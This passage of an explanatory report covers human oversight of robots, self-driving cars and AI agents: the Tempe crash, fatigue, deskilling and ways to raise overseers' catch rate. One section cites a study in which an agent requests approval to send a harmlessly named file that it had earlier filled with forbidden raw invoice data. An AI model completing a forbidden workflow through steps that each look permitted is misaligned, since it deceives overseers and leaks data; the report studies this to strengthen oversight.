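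In 2,031 of the cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the driver took over. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. The median time to resolve the conflict was about 2.1 seconds, and about a quarter of conflicts were unresolved after five seconds.

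These drivers may have reacted quickly, but brakes take time to slow a car, and the vehicle ahead may be braking as well. An employer who times an overseer only until she touches the control would miss the danger that remains while the machine is stopping. A drill should measure the time until the machine has stopped and the gap that remains.

### The Tempe crash

The most thoroughly documented failure of an overseer to act in time happened in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. The overseer, an employee of Uber's self-driving division, sat at the wheel of a test car to take over in an emergency. The car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the final seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving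 System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the pedestrian, but the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification keeps changing between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second, without an alert |
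| About 1 | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its operators routinely encountered them.

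Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The design relied on the operator to recognise the danger and take over during that second, but she received no alert that it had begun.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. To stop before reaching the pedestrian, the operator would have had to brake fully about two seconds before impact. The software detected the emergency 0.8 seconds after that point and sounded its alert a second later, so an operator who waited for the alert could not have stopped the car in time, however fast she reacted.

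The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but also described it as a typical effect of automation complacency and found that Uber had done too little to prevent it.

The operator had completed at least three weeks of training, driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode and received an award for her performance. Uber filmed her, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. The remaining operator had to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet, which sometimes meant looking away.

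The car already had a faster safeguard, Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Uber switched it off during tests because its radar and the radar of Uber's self-driving system could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before impact, which avoided the collision in 17 cases and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. Slowing the car was sometimes enough to avoid a collision because it gave the pedestrian time to get clear.

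The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so 17 out of 20 may be too optimistic. But a British research centre recreated the situation on a closed track with a dummy, and the same model of Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. It also put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera system that sent an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds.

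### Robot accidents at work

The Tempe case is unusual because investigators could reconstruct what the machine detected and where its overseer was looking. The public accounts of two well-known robot accidents come mainly from the press and contain much less detail.

In the 2023 warehouse accident, a robot arm crushed a man who, according to South Korean news reports, worked for a robotics company and was inspecting the robot's sensor. A colleague at a stop button might have saved him, but only by pressing it in the time the arm took to swing round and grip him. Cutting the power before he came within reach would have prevented the accident without anyone having to react. If the robot had to be running for the inspection, slow movement and a switch in his own hand would have given him a better chance.

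In 2021, a robot at Tesla's factory in Texas pinned an engineer who was working on nearby machines. According to press accounts, staff had switched off two robots so that the team could work safely, but left a third one running. Someone pressed an emergency stop and the engineer got free. This may well have prevented something worse, but the robot had already injured him. An overseer could have acted in time by keeping everyone out until all three robots were off.

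In both accidents, as with the Ohio robot that nobody reprogrammed after maintenance, the best opportunity to prevent harm came before the machine moved, and using it did not require anyone to outthink an AI in real time. A person checking a list at the gate would have had minutes to act, but someone watching the robot would have had a second or two.

### Stop buttons, switches and gates

Engineers have several ways to stop a machine, which differ in how much they depend on human reactions.

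| Device | What stops the machine | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Someone presses a button | See the danger, decide and reach the button |
| Enabling switch | The worker holding it lets go or squeezes hard | React, but with the switch already in hand |
| Interlocked gate | The gate opens | Nothing |
| Automatic protective stop | A sensor detects someone too close | Nothing, provided the sensor works |

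An *enabling switch* is for people who have to work near a moving robot, such as a technician teaching it a new movement. The robot can move only while the technician holds the switch in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot, because a frightened person may do either. ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, also limits the robot to 0.25 metres a second in this kind of work. At that speed, it travels only half a metre during a two-second reaction.

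An *interlock* connects a gate to the machine's controls so the machine can't start while the gate is open. If someone could reach the moving parts before they stop, the gate also needs a lock that keeps it shut until they have stopped.

In 2025, ISO revised its robot standard to include rules for robots that share a space with people, which had been in a separate document. Two methods of protecting people near these robots don't rely on an overseer to intervene. One is to monitor the distance between the robot and the person continuously, and to slow or stop the robot as they get closer. The other is to limit the robot's force so that contact doesn't cause serious injury.

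### What the EU's machinery law requires

The European Union's new law on machine safety, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually known as the Machinery Regulation, requires most machines to have an emergency stop. But these stops must be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". An employer whose main protection is a person with a stop button is therefore relying on something the law intends only as a backup.

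The regulation also directs manufacturers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", as an ergonomic principle for reducing fatigue and stress. Because people's attention declines quickly during a long watch, avoiding such monitoring is also a good way to prevent accidents. A manufacturer would find it hard to claim that a robot's design follows this principle if the robot is safe only when someone watches a screen for eight hours.

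For *autonomous mobile machinery*, such as a self-driving forklift, the regulation has specific rules about human supervision. It defines the supervisor's task as "remote non permanent surveillance", so it doesn't expect anyone to watch all the time. Where a machine has this supervisory function, several conditions apply:

- The supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, and an alert when a dangerous or unforeseen situation requires her to step in.
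- She may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state.
- She may do these things only when she can see the machine and its working area, directly or by camera, and its protective devices are working.
- If the supervisory function isn't active, the machine must not run.

The second condition protects workers, though it may look like a restriction on the overseer's authority. If the robot won't enter an occupied aisle, a remote overseer can't override it and drive it through.

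The duty to alert the supervisor doesn't help when the machine fails to recognise the danger, as in Tempe. But under the regulation, the machine must also either work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around it, or have devices that detect people and obstacles nearby, or both if the risk requires it. Its control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while a supervisor is giving it orders. This is better than human oversight alone, provided the detection device is independent of the software it backs up.

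These rules apply from January 20, 2027, when the regulation replaces the EU's machinery directive. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus also changed how the AI Act applies to machines. Manufacturers will follow requirements in the Machinery Regulation instead of directly following the Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI. The European Commission must add these equivalent requirements to the regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028.

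In the amendment, the European Union describes this as a way to avoid overlapping rules while keeping the same level of protection. The requirements to be carried over come from the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14, on human oversight. The Commission will therefore have to combine a rule that people must be able to oversee AI effectively with a law that treats their emergency stop as a backup. The two are compatible if the machine protects people within seconds and the overseer deals with slower problems, but they would conflict if a manufacturer could use the promise of human oversight to justify a weaker automatic stop.

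### Fast dangers and unforeseen ones

The measurements strongly support keeping people out of the fastest decisions. In the Tempe simulations, automatic braking 1.4 seconds before impact prevented most collisions. Judging by the takeover experiments, most people need longer than that to begin responding. Asking for human approval before an emergency stop would add delay when delay is most dangerous to the worker.

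The main objection is that designers can't foresee everything. Uber's software wasn't designed to account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk, but anyone looking through the windscreen would have known what a woman pushing a bicycle was likely to do. The NTSB found that the street lighting was good enough for the operator to have seen her.

Wang and Zhou's recordings contain similar cases in which the driver did step in. They reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers, and in 323 the car was rapidly approaching something in its path, usually another vehicle. In 97 of those, the vehicle ahead was visible in the video but was missing, late or wrong in the car's recorded signals. The recordings are good evidence that people sometimes catch dangers that are missing from the machine's own data, but they can't show whether a sensor or another component was at fault, or how often drivers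 failed to notice such a problem.

So people recognise unusual situations better than machines do, but they react more slowly. In many workplaces, an automatic stop doesn't need to recognise the situation. A scanner can stop a robot because something is 2 metres ahead, without working out whether it is a picker, a box or a fallen ladder. While the robot is stopped and nobody is in danger, the overseer can look at the camera and use her knowledge to decide whether it may continue.

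This works less well where stopping is dangerous. A forklift that brakes hard may drop its load on someone, and a car that stops dead on a motorway may be hit from behind. Frequent needless stops also create pressure to weaken the safeguard, as Uber did when it delayed braking by a second. An employer can usually make stopping safe in a warehouse by lowering speeds and securing loads, but this is harder on a public road.

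An employer can decide which dangers to leave to an overseer by comparing the time available with the time a slow but competent person needs. The driving research suggests that at least 5 to 15 seconds of warning is reasonable when the person has only one machine to control and an alert prompts her to act. Process engineers want much longer for a response from a control room, five minutes, which includes time to diagnose the problem. If a robot can reach a picker in 1.3 seconds, more training or a better screen won't give the overseer enough time, so the employer has to slow the robot down, keep it away from the picker or make it stop by itself.

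## What overseeing AI does to the overseer

An employer who uses automatic stops for fast dangers will often still want a person to handle the slower ones. That person is a worker too, and the job can harm her. Checking AI can exhaust her, she may lose the skills she needs to step in, and she may take the blame for a system she could barely control. These effects can also make her worse at catching errors, which can put the workers she is protecting at risk.

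### The strain of checking

Monitoring a system for a long time tires people even when little happens. But much of the recent evidence comes from people who check AI's work at a desk, where the problem is usually having too many decisions to make.

*'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers by the consultancy BCG. High levels of AI oversight, such as reading and interpreting text from a language model, were associated with 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Many respondents described a "fog" or "buzzing" that forced them to leave their computers, and others said they made more small mistakes. An overseer in that state would probably miss more of the AI's mistakes.

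Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that only 14% of AI users had ever experienced this kind of exhaustion, with the highest risk among people who used several tools or oversaw several agents. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* adds that AI can reduce emotional exhaustion when it takes over repetitive tasks. The same software could therefore make work easier for most of a team but harder for the person who oversees it.

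The survey can't show that oversight caused the fatigue, because people with the most demanding jobs may also have the most AI to oversee. But *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026), a paper on software engineering, gives plausible reasons why checking is hard work: people make more small decisions, switch frequently between instructing the AI and reviewing its work, and have to compare alternatives that may all look correct.

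Alami, Paja and Tiwari interviewed 21 people at a Danish software company a year after it began introducing AI (*The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, 2026). Seven of the ten software engineers described a heavier mental load. One employee felt obliged to read every line the AI produced, because whoever used the AI remained responsible for its output. Another said the work would go much faster if engineers weren't responsible for the AI's code. The company relies on the checking that tires these employees, so it couldn't solve the problem by telling them to relax.

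Remote operators and content moderators had similar problems before the current wave of AI. In a 2011 US Air Force survey, drone crews named long hours, changing shifts and staff shortages as major sources of stress, all of which an employer can address. Content moderators, who review posts that software or users have flagged, may suffer more serious harm. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who had said the work damaged their mental health. They complained mainly about violent and abusive material, so the case is weak evidence about the effects of watching robots, but it is more relevant to a safety manager who has to review footage of injuries.

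### Losing the skill to step in

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice people need to take over from it. Designers automate a process partly because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator to monitor the machine and take control when it fails. People stay good at controlling a process by doing it, and they understand it by seeing how it responds to them. After months of watching, a former expert may perform like a beginner. The operator also has to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

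The problem can get worse when the first overseers retire. Someone who drove forklifts for ten years knows how a load shifts on a bend and can tell when a self-driving forklift is cornering too fast. Her successor may never have driven a forklift. Bainbridge also pointed out that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

A formula that process engineers use for alarm responses gives a rough idea of how much practice could matter. Under the formula, an operator who practises once a month makes errors less than a quarter as often as one who practises once a year, if other conditions are the same.

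The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the roughly three months before its introduction and the three months after. It mainly measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

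| Colonoscopies without AI | Before (795) | After (648) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Colonoscopies that found cancer | 6 | 8 |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients instead of 145. The other differences in the table could easily be due to chance, and the study found no drop in advanced adenomas, although there were few of them.

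A comparison of two periods can't rule out other causes. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that other differences between the patients could still have affected the result. She also notes that the study didn't report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find.

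That omission matters because the centres seem to have become much busier. The study counted 795 colonoscopies before the AI arrived and 1,382 afterwards, of which 734 used AI. The later total excludes the first 100 at each centre, when doctors were getting used to the system. If the doctors had less time for each patient, they might have found fewer adenomas even without an effect from AI.

Omer Ahmad of University College London, whom Scimex quotes, calls the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. But it isn't a good test of Bainbridge's argument, because the doctors had plenty of practice, with an average of almost 28 years' experience, and still did nearly half of the later colonoscopies without AI. If AI caused the drop, a change of habit seems more likely than a loss of ability. The doctors may have started to wait for the software to mark growths. Zhou describes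 an experiment in which people's eyes travelled less across colonoscopy videos when AI was marking the growths. Budzyń and Romańczyk themselves told GI & Hepatology News that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior".

An overseer who has lost a skill needs practice, while one who has stopped looking may only need regular reminders that the AI misses things. The study can't show how long the effect lasts, and Sánchez found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skills after using AI.

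Patients may still be better off overall. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. The danger is greatest when the AI is off or misses something, because the overseer then has to rely on her own ability.

Some of the engineers Alami and colleagues interviewed were already trying to protect their skills. One began each day by writing code by hand, and another tried to solve a problem before asking the AI. The study didn't measure whether this worked. An employer could build such practice into the job, for instance by moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of a task, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes.

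### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened. The overseer is easy to blame because she was there and could, at least in theory, have stepped in. The people who chose the software, the staffing and the speed are harder to blame because they made their decisions months earlier, often in meetings that people no longer remember well.

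The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits this description. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but in 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber had removed the second operator and switched off the car's own emergency braking, yet only the person at the wheel faced criminal punishment. The description doesn't fully fit, because she could probably have prevented or softened the crash by paying attention, and because Uber settled with the victim's family.

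Courts sometimes place part of the responsibility on a company rather than all of it on the person nearest the accident. In August 2025, a Florida jury found a driver who had been reaching for his phone while using Tesla's Autopilot two-thirds responsible for a fatal crash, and Tesla one-third responsible. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. In algorithmic management, the Dutch regulator fined Uber itself over suspensions without human review. Who pays seems to depend a good deal on whom the law makes responsible. These cases can't show how often overseers take the blame, especially as an employer can dismiss someone after an accident without going to court.

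Fear of blame can affect an overseer before anything goes wrong. All ten engineers in the Danish study expressed anxiety about being accountable for the AI's work, compared with three of the 11 managers, architects and testers. One employee said of the AI, "It eases the load, but it increases the anxiety of doing something wrong." The interviewers' prompts included a question about being responsible for code one hadn't written, which makes the unanimous result less striking. The researchers also counted only whether people mentioned anxiety, not how severe it was.

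The company had made this worse by encouraging people to use more AI without giving them clear rules. Some employees avoided it because they didn't know what they were allowed to do. An overseer who is unsure of the rules may similarly stop every robot she has doubts about, or be too afraid to stop any.

Overseeing AI also exposes doctors to legal risk. Sánchez explains that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following an AI's wrong advice, or for ignoring available information after rejecting correct advice. The body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Their outcomes could show whether courts also consider the role of the hospital that chose the system.

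Employers can assign blame more fairly by writing down in advance what an overseer can't be expected to prevent. If a robot can reach a picker in 1.3 seconds, the risk assessment should list the automatic stop as the safeguard against that collision and name the manager who has to maintain the stop.

### Making the job bearable

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI that had marked student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt bored, tired or useless.

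The participants then designed a better screen for the task. Faas and colleagues combined the participants' ideas with a theory of good work, which holds that people need stimulation, a clear understanding of their job, autonomy, contact with others and manageable demands. The table gives illustrative examples of how three of the resulting features could work in a warehouse.

| Feature | In the grading task | In a warehouse | Possible drawback |
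|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | Different exercises and unusual answers | Watching robots, then investigating near misses | Nobody watches the robots unless someone takes over |
| Autonomy | Choosing which answers to check | Choosing which recordings to review | People may choose the easiest or most enjoyable cases |
| Feedback | Seeing how many students passed because of a correction | Seeing which stops prevented a collision | Too much information can overwhelm the overseer |

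Autonomy helped only when people also knew what their job was. The participants were free to decide how to check the tests, but many weren't sure whether they should be grading or overseeing. Some groups left out the "accept" button for each answer to reduce the temptation to regrade everything, and one separated finding errors from correcting them. A sense of purpose helped too. One participant, who focused on preventing students from failing because of an AI error, had a better experience than the rest of the group.

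Some of the participants' ideas could make oversight more pleasant but less safe. One participant wanted to start with the AI's least confident answers. That would be sensible if the AI's confidence were reliable, but an overseer who did the same in a warehouse could miss a picker whom the software had confidently classified as a box. Several participants wanted a friendly, human-like AI to talk to, which the researchers warn could increase bias and over-reliance.

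The workshops didn't measure how many errors people caught, so they are better evidence about what makes the job bearable than about what makes oversight effective. The two are linked because a bored or frustrated overseer is less likely to keep checking carefully. The task also involved no urgent decisions, whereas a person who might have to stop a robot can't choose when to pay attention. Her employer can still give her shorter monitoring periods and a say in how the robots operate.

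### How safety law could cover overseers

Safety law already has a category for much of this harm, called *psychosocial risks*. These are features of how work is designed or managed that make work-related stress more likely. *AI Systems at Work* (Karimova, 2026), a working paper for the ILO, examines how AI affects these risks for workers in general. The risks it lists include mental overload, loss of skill, reduced control over one's job and an unclear role, all of which can affect overseers.

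An ILO convention from 1981 defines health at work to include both mental and physical elements. It also calls for adapting machinery, working time and the organisation of work to workers' physical and mental capacities. Under the accompanying recommendation, employers should take all reasonably practicable steps to eliminate excessive mental fatigue. On that basis, an employer who wants someone to watch ten robots for eight hours should assess the monitoring as a hazard, as it would heavy lifting.

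National laws often don't go that far. Karimova finds that many still focus on physical safety, and that rules on psychosocial risks vary widely between countries. Existing safety rules also tend to rely on identifying risks at the design stage, but some risks from AI appear only once it is in use. An overseer's job might be manageable with four robots and exhausting after the employer adds six more, so one assessment before launch isn't enough. Karimova recommends using employment, equality and privacy law alongside safety law.

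Privacy matters because employers may monitor overseers to keep them alert. A camera that warns a drowsy overseer could save a picker's life. But a 2024 Australian code of practice recognises intrusive surveillance, such as excessive monitoring of tasks or breaks, as a workplace hazard. An employer who used the same camera to count every glance away from the screen and rate the overseer's performance could add to the strain that made her drowsy.

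## What raises the catch rate

Better working conditions help an overseer stay alert. Her employer and the developer can also change what she sees, when she sees it and how often she practises.

| Remedy | Step it should improve | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that the AI makes mistakes | Judge | Almost nothing, but may reduce trust in a good system |
| Explanations of the AI's output | Judge | Development work and reading time |
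| Recording one's own judgement first | Judge | The overseer does the whole task every time |
| Withholding some AI recommendations | Judge | Loses some correct advice |
| Sending only some cases to a person | Notice | Nobody checks the rest |
| Prompts that state consequences | Notice and judge | About twice as long per request |
| Rotation | Notice | More trained staff, more handovers |
| Second reviewer | Notice and judge | Another person's time |
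| Drills | All four | Working hours |
| Planted errors | Notice | Extra cases to check, and the work of making them realistic |

None of these remedies gives an overseer the authority to overrule the system. Only her employer can do that.

### Warnings and explanations

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested the easiest remedy, a warning, in three experiments. Participants judged whether tissue samples from invented patients had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples. It was wrong about ten of them, all of the same kind, and the mistake was easy to see.

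| Experiment | What participants read about the AI | Wrong answers where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% wrong" | 13% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% |
| 2 (198 people online) | It can be biased and make mistakes | About 17% |
| | No warning | About 30% |
| 3 (243 people online) | The same warning as in experiment 2 | 32% |
| | No warning | 35% |
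| | Warning, but no AI suggestions | 4% |

The first two experiments suggest that a warning helps, and that stating the error rate may work better than stating the success rate, though that difference could be due to chance. In the third experiment, the warning made no significant difference while the AI was giving advice. People who worked without the AI caught 96% of the cases it would have got wrong, compared with 68% for people who had its advice and a warning.

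The warning may have helped even after the researchers switched the AI off. People who had used the AI without a warning still made more of its typical mistakes than people who had never used it (24% against 6%). The figure for people who had read the warning was 15%, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups.

Knowing how often an AI fails doesn't tell people which of its answers are wrong. In the first experiment, the students who read nothing about accuracy guessed the error rate best (22%, when it was actually 17%), yet they followed the wrong advice most often. A warning is worth giving because it takes one sentence, but an employer shouldn't count it as a safeguard. A warning can also backfire. Vicente and Matute cite research in which a warning about bias made people trust a fair system less.

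Explanations should help with this problem because they show why the AI gave a particular answer. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested them on 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states (summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, 2024). The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to GI & Hepatology News, 226 clinicians saw explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 did not.

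*Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* reports that the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI, and that a standard AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, report that a deliberately biased AI lowered the same clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, to about 62%, and that explanations gave no significant protection.

The explanations were images that highlighted what the AI had relied on, and some clearly showed it using irrelevant features. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80. To reject the prediction on that basis, a clinician would have had to notice the highlighted area, realise that it had nothing to do with pneumonia, and act on that, so the explanation gave her one more thing to judge. Explanations are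 more promising where they make an answer quicker to check than to work out again.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An overseer who writes down her own answer before seeing the AI's can't be anchored by it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, on tasks ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. People kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the AI contradicted it, but switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one only 34% of the time.

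Berger and colleagues propose that a person and the AI judge each case separately, and that a second person decide when they disagree. This arrangement doesn't depend on how people respond to advice. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases.

However, the same arrangement caught fewer of the AI's errors. In disagreements where the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time. Accuracy still rose because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and the second person often confirmed its correct answers.

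This is partly because, when the AI is wrong, the final answer is right only if both people are right. If each independently recognises 70% of the AI's errors, together they correct 49% (0.7 × 0.7). An employer who wants to prevent injuries could instead have a machine stop whenever either the person or the AI sees a hazard. Any hazard the first person noticed would then stop the machine, including 70% of those the AI missed, but there would be more false alarms.

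*Withholding* some of the AI's recommendations goes further, because the overseer has to judge those cases unaided. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a method of this kind that reduces automation bias. In the best case, withholding could cut errors from more than 30% to 4%, the error rates of people with and without advice on the same samples in the third warning experiment. But to get that benefit, a developer has to know where the AI tends to be wrong, and a developer who knows that may do better to fix the AI. Withholding makes most sense for conditions in which nobody has tested the system, such as a new warehouse layout.

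### Sending fewer cases to a person

If people approve requests out of habit, it seems sensible to send them fewer. The catch rate then becomes

$$\text{catch rate} = s \times c$$

where *s* is the share of the AI's errors that reach the overseer and *c* is the share of those that she stops. Suppose she stops 60% of errors when she reviews everything. If a filter sends her 80% of the errors and she now stops 90% of them, the catch rate rises to 72%. If the filter sends her only 60% of the errors, it falls to 54%, even though she has become much better at her job.

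There is little evidence that *c* rises so much. In Yan's experiment, people who got fewer requests because an AI had screened the requests first approved a slightly larger share of the unwanted actions they saw. *s* can also become tiny. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that less than 0.01% of AI agent activity at these companies reaches dedicated human safety review, so oversight there depends almost entirely on whether the automated monitors flag the right activity.

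One option is to send a case to a person when the AI seems uncertain. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of software agents. In 72% of the runs, the record already contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. An agent that overlooks such evidence won't ask for help, which is a reason not to leave the decision to the agent. A separate program that reads the record might notice the evidence and pass it on to the overseer.

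Whether an action can be undone is an easier test for when to require human approval, because nobody has to know whether the AI is wrong. An agent can draft a rota without asking, since a manager can change it later, but it should ask before deleting inspection records. Stopping a robot is usually reversible but restarting it may not be, so a person should approve a restart after someone has entered the area. The robot should not need permission to stop.

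### Prompts that state consequences

The remaining requests should tell the overseer what she is approving. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is permitted to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send a file called `report.csv`. The recipient is allowed and the name looks harmless, but several steps earlier the agent filled the file with raw invoice data.

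In one study, 80 volunteers each had to approve or deny 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The exact action, the user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
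| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The consequence statement may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. In workflows where the violation depended on a chain of steps, the two fuller prompts led to the same number of unsafe approvals, 7 out of 30. The volunteers found both much more demanding than the short prompt, so the benefit might shrink over a long day.

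The reliability of a statement like this depends on the facts behind it. Hossain and colleagues took theirs from a separate recorder that logged what the agent did, not from the agent's own description. In a warehouse, a prompt for an inspection schedule might read "This leaves 40 forklifts without a brake check until March". To produce it, the software would have to compare the schedule with an independent list of forklifts. Thirty-three seconds is a reasonable time to spend on a schedule, but it is too long for someone overseeing ten robots with three seconds for each request.

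### Rotation, second reviewers and drills

Detection can fall steeply early in a watch, so rotating two people every 20 minutes could avoid much of the decline, if a break restores their attention. An eight-hour shift would then have 23 handovers, and after each one the new overseer has to work out what every robot is doing. A minute or two of overlap would help. The best interval probably differs between sites, and an employer can find it by measuring how many errors people catch at different points in a watch.

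Adding a second reviewer may not help catch what the first one misses. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to stop people from missing rare targets. Using two searchers reduced the problem in some experiments but not in others. Several other ideas failed, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at.

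How much a second person helps depends on that person's skill. In the datasets of Berger and colleagues, the weakest third of participants gained 17 percentage points in accuracy over ordinary AI advice when the second person came from the strongest third, but lost about one point when the second person was also weak. An employer with one experienced overseer should therefore have her settle disputed cases rather than handle routine ones.

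Drills keep up the skills that people lose when a machine does the work. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes two professions in which US law requires regular practice. Nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning, and all operators take an annual test. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total experience was.

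These rules count hours and landings, whereas an employer needs to know how much skill is left. Gan and Gan show why it is risky to wait until the AI fails and then retrain people. Suppose a team loses 10% of its skill each month without practice, and new training takes effect in the fourth month after a failure. To stay at or above the required level *K* until then, the team must start with

$$\frac{K}{0.9^3} \approx 1.37\,K$$

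or 37% more skill than the minimum. The monthly loss is an assumption, and measuring it would take repeated tests.

In their model, better automated checking also makes practice harder to justify. In one simulation, a company with a weak automated checker caught 86.8% of errors while the checker worked and 75.0% when it first broke down. A company with an excellent checker caught 99.3% while the checker worked, but its staff had stopped practising and caught only 21.5% when it failed. These numbers come from invented costs and rates of forgetting, not from real companies, but they are a reason to decide in advance what happens when the automated checker is down. If the overseers are out of practice, it may be safer to slow or suspend the work than to ask them to take over.

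### Planting known errors

An employer has to measure the catch rate to know whether any of these remedies works. Real errors are often too rare for that, and nobody can count the ones that everyone missed. *Seeded errors* solve both problems, because the people who plant them can add enough to measure and know where they are.

Airport baggage screening is a good model. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag is safe and then learns whether there was a planted image. The software records the share of planted images each screener detects. Under EU rules, many airports send screeners whose share falls below a minimum for extra training, and those screeners must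 pass a test before they screen bags again.

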